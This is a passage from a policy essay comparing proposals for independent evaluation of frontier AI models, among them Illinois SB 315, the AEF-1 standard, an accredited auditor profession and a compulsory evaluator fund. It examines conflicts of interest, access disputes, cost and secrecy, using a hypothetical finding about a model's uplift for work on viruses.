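A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audits. SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. The federal government may also try to block state AI regulation altogether. President Trump had signed an executive order against it by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

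Fortune also notes that the EU code calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. An evaluator who could rely on this access, instead of receiving it as a favour, would have less reason to leave out small criticisms. But the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, so a developer could comply and still give a critic less than she needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies must protect whistleblowers and document external evaluations in their reports to regulators.

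### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to define adequate terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises:

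- The evaluator can put any question to the model, and ideally can also examine its internal workings.
- She has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- She controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

Under the standard, anyone who holds direct equity in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should also stay out of the evaluation. This is clearer than the Illinois rule because it covers individual evaluators and their spouses.

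AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, which limits what it can reveal about an evaluator's dependence. An evaluator could have full control of the current report and still worry about access to the next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* tries to capture this dependence based on who can withdraw the evaluator's resources. It classifies a donor's grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a company's computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

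### An accredited auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a profession of private auditors with much deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. Brundage led OpenAI's work on readiness for artificial general intelligence and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Some of the paper's other contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates to do these audits.

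The proposed auditors would check a company's safety claims and judge its practices as a whole, including its use of unreleased models. They would have to disclose their financial relationships. Cooling-off periods would apply to company staff who become auditors and to auditors who take jobs at companies. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

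A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would enforce these rules. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would give auditors more to lose from a lenient report, as the re-checks did in Gujarat.

The virus finding would be more likely to be reported under this system than under the Illinois law. The auditor could choose her own measures instead of only checking the company's, so she might repeat the study. The company could correct factual errors in her draft but not influence her conclusions. Directors, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report.

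A company might still withhold a study from its auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and take less on trust. They could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

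An audit's conclusions would also lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed. This is sensible because AI models change constantly, but a company that disliked the virus result could update the model slightly and argue that the result no longer applied. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review major changes promptly, so the company might gain only a few weeks.

Rules against shopping for a lenient auditor are harder to make effective if the company still chooses its auditor. A standard contract can prevent the company from offering a lenient auditor a higher fee or an easier exit, but the company can still choose the auditor who was lenient last time.

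### A compulsory fund that assigns the auditor

*Key Institutional Considerations* would take that choice away. Its authors, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, want a law that makes AI companies pay into a fund and gives them no part in running it. Some of them work in AI evaluation themselves, so they too have an interest in the market they propose. Four bodies would divide the work:

- An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify and review the quality of their work.
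- A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, choose an evaluator for each job and pay her. It would never see her findings.
- An arbitration authority would make binding decisions when a company and an evaluator disagreed about access.
- A panel of other evaluators would re-examine disputed findings, using a reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

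Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids, and would rotate the work or hold a competition when several evaluators qualified. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but it couldn't name a replacement.

The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when she delivered her final report. She would earn nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for finding more failures. To remove another temptation, she couldn't sell the company advice on fixing what she found. American law already restricts similar sales by financial auditors to the companies they audit.

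A fund that companies join voluntarily would be weaker, because a company that received a harsh report could stop contributing. In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed such a fund in Tech Policy Press. It would also select and pay the assessors, and the Frontier Model Forum would convene the first contributors. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. These protections would cover a gap in the Illinois law.

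Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows a similar limit. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

### How the fund could still lose the finding

Under the compulsory fund, the evaluator of the virus model has no reason to please the developer, but she first needs access to the right version of the model. She asks for one that never refuses a request. The developer says that version is too dangerous to share and offers the public one, which declines to discuss viruses. If the arbitration authority sides with the developer, she never obtains the result of 10 out of 12. She must state what she couldn't assess, so readers would at least know that it wasn't tested.

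If the authority sides with her and she gets the result, the developer can dispute it or fix the problem and have her test again. The full report goes to the developer and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if corrective action is needed. The public receives a shorter statement of what she evaluated, the overall result and its limitations. That statement could truthfully record that the model passed after corrections without mentioning the 10 novices. Unresolved disputes stay in the assessment record, but the proposal includes no commitment to publish it.

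The fund therefore does more to get the finding recorded and passed to officials than to make it public. That may be the right priority for a biological risk, if officials can act. *Key Institutional Considerations* treats findings as evidence and leaves decisions to regulators and courts. It also describes a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A study of 24 volunteers with a harmless virus would probably not meet that test.

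### Too few evaluators and too little time

The most serious practical objection to the fund is the shortage of qualified evaluators, which strict conflict-of-interest rules would make worse. Suppose 20 people could run a proper virus study on an AI model. If the rules exclude seven who worked for a developer within the past year and five others who own shares in one, eight remain, enough for two teams of four. Choosing at random between two teams gives little protection if one is known to be lenient.

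*Key Institutional Considerations* suggests training and certifying more evaluators, and letting specialists work as subcontractors under a lead organisation. Subcontracting could help fairly quickly, because a virologist who has never worked in AI could join a team whose other members understand the models. Training will take longer, and nobody has yet set up the bodies that would certify evaluators.

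Assignment could also be too slow. Suppose the administrator allows three weeks for bids, two to choose a winner and two for objections about conflicts of interest. A dispute over access then takes four weeks, testing takes another four and the company's response takes three. The report arrives after 18 weeks, and by then a typical leading developer has released two newer models.

Assigning an evaluator to each developer for two years in advance would remove the first seven weeks from every assessment. The evaluator would also know the company's systems by the time a new model was ready, but might grow closer to its staff, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want to rotate assessors after a set period. A fixed two-year term seems a reasonable compromise, because the developer could not extend it as a reward or end it early as a punishment.

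### Money and secrets

Cost is a weak objection to a common fund for the largest companies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. Anthropic already plans to spend several times that amount each year on its work with Accenture. Smaller developers could pay less on a sliding scale.

The Illinois fines are small by comparison. A company that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which could be less than the price of a thorough audit. But refusing an audit would be conspicuous, and the damage to the company's reputation would probably be worse than the fine.

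Companies have better grounds to worry about secrecy. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick one whose security it trusts, and rotating auditors exposes its secrets to more people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate", which suits developers that want to keep control over access.

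Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check evaluators' security and withdraw recognition from any who mishandle confidential information. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that the auditors can't see directly, though the auditors would have to trust the system's output.

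These precautions can put the evaluator at a disadvantage. The Illinois law allows a company to forbid her from keeping notes, and without them she may be unable to prove later that the company misdescribed what she saw. Storing her notes securely at the company, with a copy held by the oversight body, would protect the secrets without leaving the company with the only copy of the evidence.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. In a pilot that MINT Lab describes, Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An arrangement like that would let different evaluators reuse a good test.

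### Who would control the fund

A common fund would concentrate power that developers now hold separately. An evaluator who offends one developer today can still work with another. Under the fund, one administrator would control most of the paid work, and an evaluator who offended it would have few other customers. If the administrator or the oversight body favoured alarming results, or reassuring ones, every evaluator would have a reason to provide them.

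Kalkar and colleagues propose several safeguards. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and disclose conflicts of interest would oversee the assignments, and a public body would approve the budget. Companies could give technical advice on what each job should involve but couldn't vote. That advice still gives them some influence, because a company that persuades the administrator to ask a narrow question is less likely to get an unfavorable finding.

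Politicians could also capture the fund. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign competitors might prefer an oversight body that rarely causes delays. The paper suggests that a nongovernmental body might be safer from political pressure and budget cuts. But that body's powers would come from a law that politicians could change. The Trump administration and the leading developers have so far backed a voluntary accord.

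Illinois could get much of the benefit without a fund if the state chose each company's auditor from a list of qualified firms and the company paid a fixed rate. Legislators would have to amend SB 315 and create the list, which could start from California's recognition scheme. Collecting money would be easier, because SB 315 already makes large developers pay the state's costs of administering the Act.
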